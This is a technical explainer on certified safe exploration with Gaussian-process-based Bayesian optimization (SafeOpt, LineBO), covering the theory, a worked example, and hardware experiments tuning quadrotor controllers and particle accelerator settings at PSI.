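# Hardware experiments with certified safe exploration on robots and physical systems

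## How a safe exploration method certifies an experiment before running it

Certified safe exploration methods are designed to run experiments on a physical system without crossing its safety limits. They are typically used for tuning, such as choosing the gains of a quadrotor's controller or the magnet currents of a particle accelerator. Better values than the present ones probably exist, but some untried values would crash the quadrotor or shut down the accelerator. An ordinary optimizer identifies bad values by trying some of them, whereas a certified method runs a new setting only if a statistical model, fitted to the trials so far, gives a high probability that the system will stay within every limit.

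Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method of this kind, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They tested it on recorded movie ratings and recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal cord injuries, so no machine was at risk. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers and robots on real hardware. Bayesian optimization is a search by repeated experiments in which a probabilistic model picks each next trial. The review credits Felix Berkenkamp's 2016 work with bringing the safe variant into robotics.

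### The problem

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, state the problem in a form that fits almost any machine. A setting a is a short list of numbers, such as two controller gains. One trial runs the system with those numbers for a fixed time and yields a performance score f(a) and one or more safety readings g(a). Each safety reading is shifted so that zero is the limit. If a robot must stay 20 centimetres from a wall, g(a) is the smallest distance during the trial minus 20 centimetres. The task is then to

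maximize f(a), with g(a) ≥ 0 in every trial.

The condition applies to the whole search, not only to its final answer. Stenger and colleagues distinguish safe Bayesian optimization, which may not break limits at any point, from constrained Bayesian optimization, which may break them on the way to an acceptable result.

A violation is any trial that crosses a safety constraint, whether or not it causes damage. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, call an input safe if the true function value satisfies the limit, whereas Stenger and colleagues apply the limit to the noisy measurement. Nobody can observe the true value on hardware, so in practice researchers count the measurements that cross the limit.

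Simulation cannot replace the hardware test, because the certificate depends on assumptions about the real machine, and a simulator includes only what its builders knew how to model. Berkenkamp and colleagues, for example, had no model of their quadrotor's proprietary onboard controller or of its time delays. Synthetic tests have a related weakness. Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions from the distribution that their algorithm assumes, which tests the algorithm fairly but doesn't test the assumption.

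Certifying an experiment requires some assumptions about g. Without them, even the first trial could violate the limits, and a good result at one setting would imply nothing about nearby settings. Safe Bayesian optimization therefore starts with a safe seed, meaning one or more settings already known to satisfy the limits, and an assumption about how quickly g can change between nearby settings, usually expressed as a Gaussian process.

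### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives, at every input, a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ. It treats the function's values at different settings as jointly Gaussian random variables, and the kernel k(a, a′) gives the covariance between any two of them. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(a, a′) = s² exp(−r² / 2ℓ²),

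where r is the distance between the two settings, s is the standard deviation of the function before any data arrive, and ℓ is the lengthscale, the distance over which similarity fades. At a distance of one lengthscale the correlation is 0.61, and at two it is 0.14. The Matérn kernels work the same way but allow rougher functions. Stenger and colleagues found a Matérn kernel with short lengthscales to be the most common choice in safe tuning.

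After n trials with readings y, the model's prediction at an untested setting a has a closed form, which Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give as

μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ (K + ν²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ (K + ν²I)⁻¹ k(a).

The matrix K contains the kernel values between every pair of past trials, and the vector k(a) contains those between a and each past trial. I is the identity matrix, and ν is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of past readings. The variance starts at its prior value and drops near tested settings.

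The readings y do not appear in the second formula, so with a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the trials took place and not on their results. This matters a good deal for safety because the error bars do not widen when the real function is much rougher than the kernel implies. Only a person or a separate fitting step can correct the kernel.

### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt keeps one GP for the performance score and one for each safety reading. A round begins with a lower and an upper confidence bound at every candidate setting,

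l(a) = μ(a) − βσ(a) and u(a) = μ(a) + βσ(a).

The confidence multiplier β is the number of standard deviations between the prediction and each bound. (Srinivas and colleagues write this number as √β, and many later papers follow them, so "β = 4" in one paper can mean the same as "β = 2" in another.)

The algorithm then computes the safe set, which contains all the settings that the model currently certifies. In Sui and colleagues' version, this set grows outward from settings already in it, using a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast g can change as the setting changes. If the lower bound at a certified setting a is l(a), then g at a neighbour a′ is at least l(a) minus L times the distance between them, and a′ joins the set if that value is at least zero. Berkenkamp and colleagues drop the Lipschitz constant in practice, because a wrong value makes the search either too conservative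 or unsafe, and the kernel already contains a smoothness assumption. They instead certify a setting if its own lower bound is at least zero for every safety constraint. They prove that this rule keeps the safety guarantee, but it becomes difficult to prove that the search will explore everything it safely could.

Not every certified setting is worth a trial. SafeOpt narrows the safe set to two groups, which may overlap:

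- **Possible optima.** A setting belongs here if its upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound anywhere in the safe set. It might still turn out to be the best one.
- **Possible expanders.** A setting belongs here if a very good safety reading, equal to its upper bound, would certify at least one setting outside the present safe set.

The algorithm picks whichever setting in the two groups has the widest gap between its bounds, runs the trial, adds the readings to the data and starts the next round. When the budget runs out, it recommends the setting with the highest lower bound on performance.

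Running expanders is useful even though many of them perform badly. Sui and colleagues tested a simpler rule that always runs the certified setting with the highest upper bound on performance. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it never tried the poor settings near the edge of the safe set, and some better settings could be certified only after those had been run. With SafeOpt's rule, the early trials go almost entirely to exploration because the most uncertain certified settings usually lie at the edge, where a mistake in the model also does the most harm.

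### A worked example

Suppose a machine has one adjustable setting and one safety constraint, and a single noise-free trial at the seed gives a margin of g = 1. The GP prior has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a squared-exponential kernel. At distance r from the seed, the correlation is c = exp(−r²/2ℓ²), and the GP formulas reduce to μ = c and σ = √(1 − c²). A setting is certified if c − β√(1 − c²) ≥ 0.

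| Distance from the seed, in lengthscales | μ | σ | Lower bound, β = 2 | Lower bound, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.15 | −0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.47 | −0.06 | −0.53 |
| 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.98 | −1.78 |

Solving for the point where the lower bound reaches zero gives the reach of the first certificate,

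r = ℓ √ln(1 + 1/β²).

With β = 2, the certified interval extends 0.47 lengthscales to either side of the seed, and with β = 3 it extends 0.32. At the edge, the predicted margin is still comfortable (0.89 for β = 2), but the uncertainty has grown too large to certify points farther out.

The reach also depends on the seed's margin. With β = 2, a seed with a margin of only 0.5 reaches 0.25 lengthscales, and doubling the prior standard deviation instead has exactly the same effect. A measurement noise of 0.2 has a smaller effect, reducing the reach from 0.47 to 0.42 lengthscales.

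Suppose SafeOpt runs its second trial at the right-hand edge of the certified region, 0.47 lengthscales out. If the margin there is again 1, the region grows to about 1.08 lengthscales on that side, a longer step than the first. If the margin has dropped to 0.4, the region grows only to about 0.66. The method therefore takes shorter steps near a limit, which works as long as the steps are short compared with the distance over which the real function falls.

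The step length, however, is proportional to ℓ, and one trial contains no information about ℓ. Suppose the true margin crosses zero 0.7 units from the seed. A lengthscale of 1 unit gives a first interval of 0.47 units, and the second trial is safe. With a lengthscale of 2 units, the same reading gives an interval of 0.94 units, and the setting at its edge, which SafeOpt tends to choose, is unsafe. The prior therefore fixes how far the first step goes before the data can correct the lengthscale, and finding good priors and seeds is a large part of using these methods in practice.

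### The guarantee and its conditions

The theorem behind SafeOpt gives probabilistic guarantees of safety and near-optimality. For any failure probability δ the user chooses, there is at least a 1 − δ probability that every trial satisfies every safety constraint. With δ = 0.05, no more than one tuning campaign in twenty should contain any violation, however many trials each campaign runs. Also with probability at least 1 − δ, after a finite number of trials the recommended setting is within a chosen tolerance of the best one that is safely reachable from the seed. SafeOpt will not find the best setting overall if it lies in a second safe region, separated from the seed's region by unsafe settings that the bounds can never certify.

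If the true functions lie between their bounds at every setting and in every round, then any setting whose lower bound is above the limit is safe. The algorithm runs only such settings, so its safety guarantee requires a β large enough for all the bounds to hold together with probability 1 − δ. If the model is right, an interval of two standard deviations covers the true value about 95 percent of the time at one fixed setting. It is much less reliable across thousands of candidate settings and dozens of rounds, and the algorithm favors settings where the interval is wide.

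Two different assumptions lead to a valid β, and they mean different things. The first option is to assume that the unknown function is a random draw from the GP itself. For N candidate settings, Srinivas and colleagues show that in round n it suffices to take

β = √(2 ln(N n² π² / 6δ)).

For a grid of 50 by 50 settings and δ = 0.05, β is about 4.8 in the first round and 6.0 in the thirtieth. In the worked example, a β of 4.8 shortens the first step from 0.47 lengthscales to 0.21. The probability is taken over functions as well as noise, so the guarantee describes an average over machines of the assumed kind and may fail for the particular machine being tested.

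The stricter option treats the function as fixed but unknown, perhaps even chosen by an adversary, and leaves only the noise to chance. It then needs an RKHS norm bound B, an assumed upper limit on how complex the function is under the chosen kernel. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the collection of functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel.) In the form that Fiedler and colleagues describe as the most common in the analysis of SafeOpt-type algorithms, the multiplier is

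β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R is the scale of the noise and γ, the maximum information gain, measures how much the trials so far could at most have told about the function. It rises with the number of trials, and for the squared-exponential kernel the known limit on its growth gets steeper with each additional setting to tune.

In the worked example, a function with this kernel and a margin of 1 at the seed can reach zero within 0.47 lengthscales only if its norm exceeds √5, about 2.24. The first interval with β = 2 is therefore safe for every function with a norm up to 2.24, but may not be for functions with a larger norm. Few engineers could say whether the norm for a given machine is 2 or 20. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, call a tight bound on it "notoriously difficult" to obtain in practice.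 They return to a more general form of the random-draw assumption. Their algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the data and uses the highest and lowest values among them as the bounds. This removes the need to know the norm, but the bounds are only as good as the method for generating the functions.

Neither assumption implies the other, so a function can satisfy one theorem's conditions but not the other's. For example, a random draw from a GP has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, because such draws are rougher than any function in the RKHS.

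The guarantee also requires that the seed is actually safe and that the kernel is correct, including its lengthscale, since a function in the space of a kernel with one lengthscale may not belong to the space of the same kernel with another. The noise must have a known scale and thin tails, so a sensor that occasionally produces extreme errors violates the condition. The original version of SafeOpt also needs a valid Lipschitz constant. Tuning experiments on hardware rarely meet all these conditions, and most use a hand-picked β of 2 or 3. Berkenkamp and colleagues liken this choice to limiting the chance of failure in each trial rather than over the whole run.

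### Certifying trials and certifying actions

SafeOpt certifies a setting between trials. The machine returns to its starting condition, the algorithm has no time limit for its computation, and the GP relates a handful of numbers to the outcome of a complete run. Sui and colleagues restrict themselves to decisions that "do not cause state transitions", meaning that one trial does not affect the outcome of the next. This simplification makes the strong guarantee possible, but it also has drawbacks. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) mentions two of them: safe Bayesian optimization typically ignores the step-by-step structure of control problems, and it handles only a few parameters. The limit on parameters comes partly from the need to check bounds on a grid. With 50 levels per setting, two settings make 2,500 candidates and ten make about 10¹⁷.

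Other methods certify actions while the machine is moving. A controller may issue a hundred commands a second, and each command changes the position and speed from which the next one starts. The certificate must therefore cover what can happen after a command as well as its immediate effect. A car at full speed 30 metres from a wall has hit nothing yet, but it may already be too close to avoid the wall. The certificate is usually a set of states from which some sequence of actions still avoids every limit. Reachability analysis computes such a set from a model of the motion. A control barrier function describes one by a formula whose value the controller must keep at or above zero. Predictive controllers plan a short trajectory at every step and require it to stay within the limits with some room for error. Where these methods use a GP, it typically models the motion, for example the difference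 between the predicted and the actual next state, rather than the outcome of a trial.

Action-level certificates can handle far larger systems. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes learned safety filters, which are programs that override unsafe commands. These filters kept a four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state upright while people pulled hard on it. Unlike SafeOpt, action-level certificates need a model or simulator of the motion.

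The two kinds of method also differ in how they can respond when a certificate is wrong. A filter that checks every command has another chance to react a hundredth of a second later. Plain SafeOpt cannot stop a trial once it has begun, so an interlock (a hardware system that shuts the machine down when a limit is crossed) or a person has to stop it.

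## Growing a safe set of controller gains on quadrotors

Manufacturers of quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors, often supply controller gains that are safe but far from optimal. These gains give SafeOpt the safe seed it needs, and each trial flight takes only a few seconds. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause were the first to apply safe Bayesian optimization to a real robot. They presented the result at a robotics conference in 2016. Their method needed no model of how the quadrotor moves, unlike methods that protect it with precomputed reachable sets.

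### Thirty flights with two gains

The vehicle was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, and an overhead motion-capture system measured its position, velocity, pitch angle and angular velocity. The researchers tuned only its motion along one horizontal axis and left the other directions and the heading to separate controllers. At each time step, the control law computed a desired pitch angle,

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂ẋ,

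where x is the position, r the target position and ẋ the velocity. The gain k₁ sets how strongly the vehicle reacts to a position error, and k₂ damps the motion. The command then went to Parrot's onboard controller, whose workings the researchers did not know.

Useful gains are negative in this convention. The search covered a grid of 10,000 pairs, with both gains between −0.6 and 0.1. The researchers deliberately included positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. The seed was (−0.4, −0.4), with which the quadrotor flew stably but badly. Lowering the gains further made the controller unstable, so there were unsafe settings on both sides of the seed.

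In each trial the quadrotor had five seconds to move one metre. The cost was a weighted sum of the squared position error, velocity, pitch, angular velocity and pitch command over 350 time steps, and a lower cost meant a higher performance score. The only safety constraint was a floor on that same score: no trial was to perform significantly worse than the starting gains. The floor has to lie somewhat below the starting score, because a seed with no margin cannot certify any of its neighbours. (The printed formula appears to contain a sign error, since it puts the starting gains themselves below the floor.)

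The GP used β = 2 and a Matérn kernel with a lengthscale of 0.05 for both gains, so the grid was 14 lengthscales wide in each direction. Steps are shorter with this kernel than with the squared-exponential one. In the worked example above, the first step would shrink from 0.47 lengthscales to 0.32. Here, 0.32 lengthscales is a change of 0.016 in a gain.

The researchers also set the noise standard deviation to twice the prior standard deviation, mostly to allow for errors in the vehicle's position at the start of a trial. With that much assumed noise, the first reading moves the prediction at the tested setting only a fifth of the way from the prior mean to the reading. This may be why the first three trials were so close together.

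None of the 30 trials fell below the floor. After the first few flights near the seed, the search took wider steps to expand the safe set, then tested more closely spaced gains around the best ones. The starting controller responded poorly to the one-metre step, whereas the tuned one moved to the target quickly and smoothly. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer with the same model would have begun at (0.1, 0.1), the corner where the model is most uncertain and the controller is unstable.

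This is a good result for a method that had never been tested on a robot, but it comes from one run of 30 flights. If each flight had a 9 percent chance of a violation, 30 flights would still have no violations about one time in seventeen. Choosing β = 2 doesn't provide much more assurance. If the model is exactly right, a setting at the edge of the safe set has about a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe, so 30 independent trials at the edge would have about a 50 percent chance of at least one violation. Most of the real trials were not at the edge, so the true risk was presumably lower, but the theorem's guarantee for a whole campaign did not apply.

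### Certifying gains without a Lipschitz constant

Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant of the original SafeOpt, partly because it was one more number to tune. Their kernel already limits how fast the function can change. This limit depends on the ratio of the prior standard deviation to the lengthscale, and a separately chosen constant may contradict it.

Removing the Lipschitz constant means each round needs more computation. With the constant, checking whether a setting is a possible expander takes a simple subtraction for each neighbour. Without it, the algorithm has to add an imaginary reading at the setting's upper bound, recompute the GP and count how many new settings would become safe. SafeOpt only runs the most uncertain candidate, so the program avoids repeating this slow check for thousands of settings by going through them in order of decreasing uncertainty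 and stopping at the first expander. Each round's computation took well under a second on an ordinary laptop, so the flights could continue without interruption.

The smoothness assumption now lies entirely in the kernel, so the kernel's parameters matter even more. In the journal version of the work, Berkenkamp and colleagues explain why they fix these parameters before the first flight and never refit them. Refitting during the search, by the usual GP method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, is known to give poor results because a Bayesian optimizer chooses its own data. For example, a few early trials in a flat region could suggest a long lengthscale, which would make the bounds too narrow farther out. Berkenkamp and colleagues advise choosing lengthscales that are too short rather than too long, which requires extra flights but preserves the guarantee.

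### The crash under a performance-only constraint

The first experiment used one number for both performance and safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues then extended SafeOpt to handle several safety constraints in a February 2016 preprint that became the journal article. One of their experiments shows why this was necessary.

They kept the one-metre step but switched to a nonlinear controller, which computes a desired acceleration,

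ẍ = (1/τ²)(x_des − x) + (2ζ/τ)(ẋ_des − ẋ),

and solves the equations of motion for the angles that produce it. The two tuning parameters are the time constant τ, which sets how quickly the vehicle should respond, and the damping ratio ζ. The search started at τ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.8. The lengthscale was again 0.05, although the prior was more cautious in other respects because the researchers expected a less smooth performance function. This time the performance measure was the root-mean-square tracking error alone, with no term for control effort or angular velocity.

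Safety again meant keeping performance above a minimum, and the search certified time constants τ as low as 0.3. Since the position gain is 1/τ², lowering τ from 0.9 to 0.3 makes the controller react nine times as strongly to a position error. Such high gains also amplify measurement noise. The quadrotor eventually had a serious crash, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

The safety certificate failed for two reasons. First, tracking error does not penalize overly aggressive gains before they become dangerous. The cost in the first experiment did, because it included the pitch command and the angular velocity. With tracking error, a more aggressive controller usually reaches the target sooner and scores better until the vehicle loses control. Second, the score then drops abruptly, which violates the assumption that nearby settings have similar scores. The GP had been fitted only to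 good and improving results, and it wrongly certified the next setting as safe.

To fix this, the researchers added a second constraint, which required the maximum angular velocity during the trial to stay at or below 0.5 radians per second (about 29 degrees per second). A quadrotor with excessive gains oscillates around its target, so a sensor can detect the problem from its angular velocity before a crash. The one-metre step is difficult to fly with a peak below 0.4 radians per second, so even good settings had a margin of less than 0.1 radians per second.

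With both constraints in place, the search stopped expanding before it reached the dangerous region. It could no longer lower the time constant freely, so it tested higher damping ratios, which allowed slightly lower time constants without exceeding the angular velocity limit. The best settings in the safe set combined a short time constant with a high damping ratio.

A SafeOpt certificate covers only the quantity that the engineer chooses to measure, so it protects against crashes only as well as that quantity predicts them. People who knew how quadrotors fail chose angular velocity as that quantity. The measurement also has to worsen gradually as the vehicle approaches the safety limit. A reading that recorded only whether the vehicle crashed would describe the danger perfectly, but it would be useless to a GP because it would stay constant until the first failure.

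### Circle flights and transfer to higher speeds

The next task was to follow a point moving at 1 metre per second around a circle with a radius of one metre. Berkenkamp and colleagues kept the nonlinear controller and limited the root-mean-square tracking error to 0.2 metres and the angular velocity around each horizontal axis to 0.5 radians per second. The quadrotor always pointed towards the centre of the circle. A perfect flight in that orientation would involve no rotation around the horizontal axes, so any such rotation was a sign of unsafe behaviour.

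The starting time constant was too long, so the quadrotor lagged behind the moving reference point and flew a smaller circle than intended. SafeOpt found settings with a shorter time constant that let the quadrotor follow the circle closely, and every setting it tried stayed within the limits. Aggressive settings were less of a problem here than in the step experiment because the reference point moved steadily instead of jumping by a metre.

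The researchers then asked how fast the quadrotor could fly the circle without breaking the same limits. Starting a new search at every speed would have wasted the earlier flights. They instead treated speed as a context, meaning a variable that affects the outcome but that the optimizer does not choose. The GP covers settings and speeds together through a product of two kernels,

k((a, v), (a′, v′)) = k_a(a, a′) · k_v(v, v′),

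so a flight provides information about another one only if both the settings and the speeds are similar. A new flight at 1.2 metres per second can use data from flights at 1.0, but with wider error bars.

The lengthscale for speed was 0.25 metres per second, so flights at 1.0 metre per second give almost no direct information about flights at 1.8. The correlation over this distance is below 3 percent with either of the kernels discussed so far. The method therefore had to raise the speed in stages. At each stage, the researchers set the speed to the highest value at which the model could still certify at least one pair of settings, and data from the new flights then supported the next increase.

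The quadrotor reached 1.8 metres per second, and any further increase would have violated the limit on tracking error. This is physically plausible, because going from 1.0 to 1.8 metres per second on a circle with a one-metre radius raises the required sideways acceleration from 1.0 to 3.2 metres per second squared and the bank angle from about 6 to 18 degrees. At the higher speed the actuators reached their limits, the best settings had a longer time constant, and the gains that had been ideal at low speed were no longer safe.

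The safety proof extends to contexts under one additional assumption, that at least one safe setting is known for every context that occurs. In these flights the researchers could ensure this by choosing the speed themselves. A context such as weather or battery charge can change to a value for which no setting has been certified, and the algorithm then has to stop and get a safe setting from an expert.

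### Tuning more than two gains

All these experiments tuned only two parameters, partly because checking every point of a grid quickly becomes impractical with more.

In 2017, Duivenvoorden and colleagues, including Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, proposed a grid-free method for tuning adaptive controllers. According to *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022), the method finds the next trial by solving auxiliary optimization problems with particle swarms. A particle swarm is a set of candidate points that move through the space of settings, each attracted to the best points found so far. The points move only within the GP model, so the swarm can examine many candidates between flights without risking the vehicle. The public SafeOpt software includes a swarm version in which the user sets the number of particles and the uncertainty level below which the search stops expanding.

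The swarm doesn't have to weaken the safety check, because the program can still compute the lower bound at the setting it is about to run. But it does weaken the claim that the search will find everything it safely could, because a swarm may miss the one expander that leads to better settings, while a grid search examines every candidate. In their journal article, Berkenkamp and colleagues call the extension heuristic. They also mention that choosing a suitable prior is difficult in high dimensions, a problem that swarms do not solve. Every additional gain needs its own lengthscale, and one that is too long can make the certificate false.

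*Opening the Black Box* narrows the search space before the safe search begins. To find regions likely to contain good controllers, it runs a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates good candidates, on a simulator that needs little compute but may be inaccurate. A method such as SafeOpt then searches only those regions. The test case was a quadrotor position controller with 48 parameters. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate enough to certify anything, but if it is badly wrong, it can exclude the best settings.

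### Restarting when the vehicle changes

SafeOpt treats old and new data as equally valid. If a propeller wears or the payload changes, some settings in the safe set may no longer be safe, but the plain algorithm does not remove the old readings that support them. Flight speed can be measured and used as a context, but there may be no suitable measurement for propeller wear or a changed payload.

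Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, detect changes from the performance readings alone. After every flight, their algorithm compares the reading y with the GP's prediction for those gains and signals a change if

|y − μ| > ¾√ρ σ + ¼w,

where √ρ is a confidence multiplier and w an allowance for measurement noise, both of which grow slowly with the number of flights since the last restart. In the underlying theory, both terms appear in full. The researchers added the fractions because the full threshold eventually becomes so large that it can miss real changes. A false alarm costs a few flights, whereas a missed change may cost a vehicle, so a threshold that is too sensitive is the better error.

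When the test signals a change, the algorithm returns to a backup controller, discards all the old data except the last reading, which triggered the test, sets a new performance limit relative to the backup's current performance, and starts exploring again. This is safe assuming that the backup controller is stable before and after any change, and that the gains in use when the change happens do not crash the vehicle on the next flight. The second assumption is needed because the test can detect a change only after a reading, so no certificate covers the first flight after a change.

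Holzapfel and colleagues tuned four gains of the position controller on a Crazyflie 2.1, a very small quadrotor, and measured its position with a camera system. They used the gains from the manufacturer's firmware as the backup. They let each gain range from 0 to 10, which included many unstable combinations. The lengthscales came from simulation and ranged from 0.025 to 0.75, so the search space was 13 to 400 lengthscales wide, depending on the gain. They used a constant β of 2 and acknowledged that a growing β would be safer, but the battery did not last long enough for the slower search. A hardware run had at most 20 flights, no more than nine of them for learning. In so few steps, SafeOpt could explore only a small neighbourhood of the factory gains and did not have time to find the best ones.

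The researchers compared three methods: SafeOpt that learns throughout the run, SafeOpt that stops learning after a fixed budget and keeps flying with the best gains it found, and their restarting method with the same budget. The change always came after the budget ran out. In the most severe test, they multiplied the inner attitude controller's gains by a constant, which has the same effect as giving the controller the wrong moment of inertia for the vehicle.

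| Method | Crashes in simulation (attitude gains × 0.65) | Crashes on hardware (attitude gains × 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, learning throughout | 50 of 50 runs | 2 of 10 runs |
| SafeOpt, fixed learning budget | none | 2 of 10 runs |
| Restarting method | none | none in 10 runs |

In simulation, continuing to explore from an outdated safe set eventually crashed the vehicle every time, even though the change was milder than on the real vehicle. The hardware result points the same way but is much weaker evidence. Even if all three methods had the same crash risk, four crashes spread at random over 30 runs would leave the restarting method with none about 18 percent of the time.

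SafeOpt with a fixed budget crashed even though it had stopped exploring before the change. Holzapfel and colleagues attribute these crashes to successive flights on the real vehicle not being fully independent. They paused between flights, but the previous gains still had some influence on the next flight, so even this simple laboratory set-up met SafeOpt's condition of independent trials only approximately.

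Two milder tests changed only the flight path. When a flat figure eight became an hourglass shape, performance hardly changed, and the restarting method correctly kept using its existing data. When the figure eight was changed to include variations in altitude, the method restarted and found better gains than its competitors. The published performance curves for hardware include only the runs without failures, which favors the methods that crashed.

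### Recent flights from a model-based seed

*Data-Driven Task-Specific Optimization of H∞ Controllers via Bayesian Optimization* (Manzoni and Lovera, 2025) started from a controller designed by H∞ synthesis instead of factory settings. H∞ synthesis uses a mathematical model to compute a controller that remains stable and performs acceptably over a wide range of conditions. The resulting controller is cautious, particularly in fast manoeuvres that take the vehicle far from the conditions for which the model is accurate. Safe Bayesian optimization then used experimental data to adjust the parameters for one specific task. In simulations and experiments on a quadrotor, the combination reduced the position tracking error by up to 60 percent.

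A year later, the same researchers, Manzoni and Lovera, raised a more basic objection in *SC-BO* (2026). They argue that safe Bayesian optimization cannot formally guarantee stability, because stability is a property of the vehicle and controller as a whole and no finite set of readings can establish it. Berkenkamp and colleagues had relied on the practical argument that an unstable controller will usually score badly if the trial is long enough. A five-second trial may be too short, since an oscillation that doubles every five seconds would only double during the trial but would grow about 4,000-fold in a minute.

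Manzoni and Lovera's alternative checks each proposed controller against a model before trying it. The controller must remain stable even if the real vehicle's response differs from the model by up to 3 decibels in gain (a factor of about 1.4) or 20 degrees in phase. If a proposal fails the check, the algorithm replaces it with a nearby controller that passes. On a detailed quadrotor simulator with nine controller parameters, every controller the method evaluated met this requirement, and the method performed competitively with the safe Bayesian methods. They did not test it on a real quadrotor. The certificate requires a model whose errors stay within the stated margin, and Berkenkamp's group had no accurate model of the AR.Drone, whose onboard controller is undisclosed.

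## Searching one line at a time on particle accelerators and free-electron lasers

A particle accelerator has far more settings than a quadrotor's position controller, so SafeOpt cannot check every combination on a grid. The machine sends a beam of charged particles through a long chain of magnets and radio-frequency cavities. Operators regularly adjust the strengths of the focusing magnets (quadrupoles), the beam's target positions at its monitors, and the accelerating fields. They tune these by trial and error on the machine itself, because simulations are rarely accurate enough and the best settings drift over time.

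The most important safety constraint is beam loss. Particles that stray from the beam hit the surrounding equipment, which can damage it and make it radioactive. Accelerators therefore have interlocks that stop the beam when a loss reading crosses its limit, so a violation usually interrupts the beam rather than damaging hardware. Even so, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) write in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* that restarting the machine is time-consuming and that operators often rule out crossing the limits altogether.

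Researchers tested safe Bayesian optimization on two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institut (PSI) in Switzerland. The High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) produces a 1.3-megawatt proton beam, and beam losses limit its performance. SwissFEL, a free-electron laser, accelerates short bunches of electrons and sends them through undulators, long rows of permanent magnets in which the electrons emit X-ray pulses. Its operators want high pulse energy but low losses, because lost electrons gradually demagnetize the undulators. On both machines, the settings already in use can serve as the safe seed.

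### Replacing the grid with a line

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, introduced LineBO, which searches along one straight line at a time. A line through a space of 40 settings is still one-dimensional, so a computer can check it as easily as a single setting. The 2022 version, A-LineBO (the A stands for ascent), repeats four steps:

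1. Run 2d trials in a small ball around the best setting found so far, where d is the number of settings to tune.
2. Find the certified setting in the ball with the best predicted performance. The direction from the old best setting to this one becomes the search direction.
3. Run ten trials along the line through the new setting in that direction, all at certified points.
4. Take the setting on the line with the best predicted performance as the centre of the next ball.

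With 16 magnets, one round takes 32 trials in the ball and 10 on the line. *Automation of accelerator tuning with safety constraints using Bayesian Optimisation* (Snuverink, 2022), a talk by one of the PSI researchers, gives about five seconds per trial at HIPA. At that rate, a round lasts about three and a half minutes. A simpler variant, C-LineBO, skips the trials in the ball and adjusts one setting at a time.

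Kirschner and colleagues checked 300 evenly spaced points on each line. In the ball, the program checks 500 random points instead. Random sampling may miss the best point, but it does not weaken the safety check, as with particle swarms. All readings go into one GP that covers the whole space, so trials on earlier lines help certify points on later ones.

The method also runs fewer trials at the edge of the safe set than SafeOpt does. It first finds the setting with the highest upper bound on performance, ignoring safety, and the machine runs that setting if it is certified. Otherwise, the algorithm considers two certified settings: the one with the highest upper bound on performance, and the one closest to the uncertified setting. It runs the second if the model's uncertainty about a safety reading there is greater than its uncertainty about performance at the first. The safe set therefore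 grows mainly towards settings that might perform well.

Searching along lines can miss the best setting even when every certificate is correct. If the safe set is U-shaped, with the seed in one arm and the optimum in the other, a straight line between them crosses the unsafe gap, whereas SafeOpt can work its way around the bend. The original LineBO paper acknowledges this problem but argues that it may matter little in practice, especially if the limits are not close to the optimum. HIPA is a favourable case because the goal is to reduce the total loss and the constraints are limits on individual losses, so better settings also tend to be safer.

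With random directions, the theoretical bound on the number of lines needed to find the global optimum grows exponentially with the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the function varies. If 40 settings affect the beam through only three combinations, the effective dimension is three. Near an optimum, where the function is shaped like a bowl, the required number of trials grows only polynomially with the number of settings.

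### The step limit and the safety margin

The 2022 version adds a limit on how far the settings may move. The feedback systems that keep an accelerator's beam stable may not be able to follow an abrupt change. Moving the magnets slowly to a distant setting would avoid this problem but lengthen every trial. The variants whose names end in "-loc" therefore keep each new trial on a line within a distance η of the current best setting. Kirschner and colleagues used η = 0.1, or 10 percent of the allowed range.

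They also added a safety margin τ. Each constraint is a loss reading relative to its limit,

g = (reading − limit) / limit,

so g is −1 when there is no loss and 0 at the limit. (The sign is the reverse of the one used for the quadrotors, so g must stay at or below zero.) The algorithm certifies a setting only if the upper bounds of all the constraints are at or below −τ. With τ = 0.1, the bound must stay 10 percent below the limit. The margin is necessary because the GP predicts the average reading at a setting, whereas an interlock responds to the actual, noisy reading. A setting with an average just below the limit would trip the interlock nearly half the time.

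The GP had a Matérn kernel with a lengthscale of 0.2 (a fifth of the allowed range) and a prior standard deviation of 1. The confidence multiplier β was only 1, so even if the model is exactly right, the average reading at the edge of the safe set has about a 16 percent chance of exceeding the upper bound. As with the quadrotors, the theorem's guarantee for a whole campaign did not apply.

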